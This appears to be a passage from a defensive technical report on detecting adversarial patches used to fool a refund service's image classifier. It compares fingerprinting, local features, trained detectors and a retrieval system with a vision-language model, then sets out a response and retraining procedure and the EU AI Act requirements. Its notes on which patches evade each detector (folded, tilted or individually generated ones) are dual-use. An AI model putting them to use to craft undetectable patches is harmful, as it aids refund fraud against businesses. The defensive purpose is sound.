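Once the service has a copy of a patch, it can search for that pattern, for example with an image fingerprint. This is a short code that changes little when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. PDQ, a fingerprint from Meta, reduces a picture to a 64 by 64 greyscale image and keeps 256 bits that describe its coarse structure. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) found that PDQ worked almost perfectly on resized and converted pictures but much worse on rotated or cropped ones.

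The service can use a fingerprint of the whole picture to catch a customer who reuses somebody else's photograph of mouldy fruit, which is an easier fraud than using a patch. To find the same sticker in photographs of different kitchens, it has to compare overlapping regions of each upload with the stored pattern. *D²LV* (2021), a method for finding copied images, compares crops in this way to detect a known picture that somebody has pasted over another one.

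Comparing uploads region by region creates more chances for false matches. With 50 regions per upload and 200 stored patterns, a million uploads a day require 10 billion comparisons. At a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons, the service would get about 1,000 false matches a day. With only one stored pattern, it would get about five. The service should therefore search only for patterns currently in use.

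*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested 21 image fingerprinting methods. At the same false-match rate of one in ten million, the best method found 75.5% of altered copies. Near-identical pictures in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches, and familiar cereal boxes might cause them here.

Local features work better for a sticker that is tilted or partly hidden. The software finds distinctive points, such as corners, and describes the area around each one with a list of numbers. It then looks for similar points in the stored pattern and can check whether the matches fit a single shift, rotation and change of size. This check may not be worth including, since Kazempourradi and colleagues found that it didn't improve detection under the same limit on false matches.

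*Performance Evaluation of SIFT Descriptor against Common Image Deformations* (2018) tested SIFT, a classic type of local feature, on pictures of woven mats. On average, 61.5% of the points matched after JPEG compression, but only 7.4% did after a change of viewpoint and 1.6% after blurring. At those rates, a sticker with 300 points would keep about 22 matches from a new viewpoint and about five after blurring, and five may be too few to distinguish from chance.

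Folding bends the pattern, so the matches no longer fit one simple movement. *Enhancing Deformable Local Features by Jointly Learning to Detect and Describe Keypoints* (Potje, Cadar and colleagues, 2023) compared local features on 833 pairs of pictures of bending objects. The older ORB method correctly matched 20% of the points, while the paper's own method, which learns to allow for bending, matched 53%. In searches of a collection for other pictures of the same deformed object, the best methods scored between 96% and 99%. A search can therefore succeed even when about half the points fail to match, although these tests don't give the rate of false alarms among a million unrelated pictures.

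According to Fast Company Middle East, most of the noRecognition designs repeat the same tile so that the pattern survives when the fabric is cut and appears in whatever part of the garment the camera sees. The repetition helps a matching system by giving it a complete tile to find, but it also makes the geometry harder to check, because a point may match the same point in the wrong tile.

A patch detector trained on collected patches doesn't need an exact copy of a new patch to detect it. In the retraining test by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard improved on both kinds of clothing pattern left out of its training. The object detector's average precision rose from 52.2 to 73.2 on one kind and from 50.2 to 70.9 on the other. These gains are encouraging for individually generated patterns, but both kinds came from published research, and a new generator's patterns may differ more from the training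 patches.

The likely effects of printing, folding and individual patterns are:

| Method | Printing | Folding | A different pattern for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of regions | Small colour changes do little harm, but a tilted sticker may not match | Usually prevents a match | Prevents a match |
| Local features | Blur and tilt remove many points | Flat parts can still match | Prevents a match unless the patterns share pieces |
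| Trained patch detector | Should work if the training pictures include prints | Should work if they include folds | May work if the training patches come from the same generator |

*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) combines matching with a vision-language model. The system divides a picture into a grid, turns each cell into a list of numbers and looks for similar entries in a database of known patches. It then shows the vision-language model the closest examples and asks whether the picture contains a patch. Adding a new patch to the database requires no retraining. Building a database of 3,500 examples took about 25 minutes with one process and less than four minutes with six processes.

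With Gemini 2.0, the system was 98% accurate on 400 pictures, half of them attacked, compared with about 60% for matching alone. The database included patches made with Brown and colleagues' method, one of the two attacks tested, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar patches. Even if the system raised no false alarms on the 200 clean pictures, its false positive rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 false alarms a day. The system takes 2.25 seconds per picture, so the refund service should reserve it for uploads that a faster check has already flagged.

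### From the first sighting to a new model

Suppose a reviewer notices the same sticker in claims from three customers. The service then takes these steps:

1. Obtain the pattern. The original file is best. A crop from an upload may be good enough for matching but too blurred to reproduce the effect.
2. Reproduce the effect on the current model, with a random pattern of the same size as a control. If the sticker does no more harm than the control, the service doesn't need a new model.
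3. Estimate how often people have used it.
4. Add a temporary rule that holds matching claims for review, with an expiry date.
5. Retrain the classifier on the new patch together with the old ones.
6. Check the new model for lost accuracy.
7. Release it to a small share of uploads first, then to all of them, and keep monitoring.

The service can rehearse all this with one of the public patterns from Pintor and colleagues.

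To estimate past use, the service can run the matching rule on its stored uploads. Suppose it finds 150 matches in the last 30 days and 30 in an equally large set from before the sticker existed, which must be false matches. That leaves about 120 real matches. If the rule catches 60% of test pictures with the sticker, people have used it about 200 times. If the sticker succeeds in 40% of cases, the service has paid about 80 false claims, which comes to about $480 at the average refund.

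Retraining a model on a new attack can make it less accurate against earlier attacks and on clean images. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a classifier of small photographs against one type of attack and then fine-tuned it on another. Accuracy against the first attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.2% to 80.9%. The attacks changed the whole picture, so these figures don't apply directly to patches.

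Mixing the old attack into the fine-tuning kept accuracy against it at about 57%. The researchers also tried adding a penalty to the training objective:

λ × average of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖,

where h(x) is the list of scores that the network gives a clean picture, x′ is an attacked version of that picture and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages the network from changing its scores much under attack. With the penalty in both rounds of training, accuracy against the first attack fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%, even without the old attack in the mix. Fine-tuning took 4.2 hours instead of 2.8.

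A small loss of clean accuracy can do more harm than the patch. Suppose the service tests its old and new models on 20,000 labelled pictures. The new model gets 230 wrong that the old one got right, and gets 170 right that the old one got wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 0.3 percentage points lower, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 points. At a million uploads a day, that means 3,000 extra errors daily. If people use the sticker 200 times a day and it succeeds in 40% of cases, it causes 80 errors a day. In that case, the service should keep the temporary rule and continue working on the model.

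After a release, the service can still use the rule to check whether the new model labels matching uploads correctly. If matches become rare while suspicious claims continue, users may have switched to another pattern.

### Which delays matter, and when to tell the vendor

The sticker causes 80 false refunds each day it goes unnoticed. Suppose the temporary rule stops 80% of them, leaving 16 a day until the new model is released. Each day of delay in adding the rule then adds 64 false refunds, while each day of delay in releasing the model adds 16. If the rule is ready after one day and the model after 14, the total is 80 + 13 × 16 = 288 false refunds, compared with 1,120 without the rule. The service should therefore focus on noticing the patch and adding the rule quickly, and take enough time to test the new model properly.

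A shop that bought its classifier can usually obtain the pattern, reproduce the effect and add a matching rule around the model, but it may need the vendor to retrain the model. It should contact the vendor as soon as it has reproduced the effect, without waiting for the exposure estimate. A useful report includes the pattern, sample pictures, the model version, the patch size and the success rates for the patch and the control. The vendor can then warn other customers with the same model and agree on a release date. A shop whose contract doesn't specify how quickly the vendor must respond may have to rely on the temporary matching rule for months.

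The vendor can also send other customers a fingerprint instead of the working file. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that attackers can reconstruct recognisable pictures from PDQ codes, so a fingerprint doesn't keep the pattern entirely secret. But a PDQ code has only 256 bits, while a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels normally takes up 60,000, so a reconstruction would probably be too coarse to work well as an attack.

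### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers this type of attack, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 5 of Article 15, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which clearly includes adversarial patches. A response procedure like the one above is therefore relevant to compliance as well as to the model's robustness.

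Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but it sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't require certified defences. Providers must also state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Technical standards should eventually make these requirements more specific. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that a provider who follows the standards will be presumed to conform once the EU has published them in its Official Journal.

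The dates for the high-risk rules changed in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. The refund service probably falls outside these fields, but a system that identifies people from their faces could be covered.

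According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems already on the market before December 2027 must comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider that retrains an older model after an attack should check whether the update counts as a substantial modification. The amendments also exclude AI that only improves convenience or performance from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

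A sector rule can cover adversarial examples without naming them. The UN's cybersecurity regulation for vehicles, in the text on EUR-Lex, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that one or more threats can exploit. That definition seems broad enough to include a road-sign classifier's weakness to stickers, so a car maker should consider patches in its application for approval.
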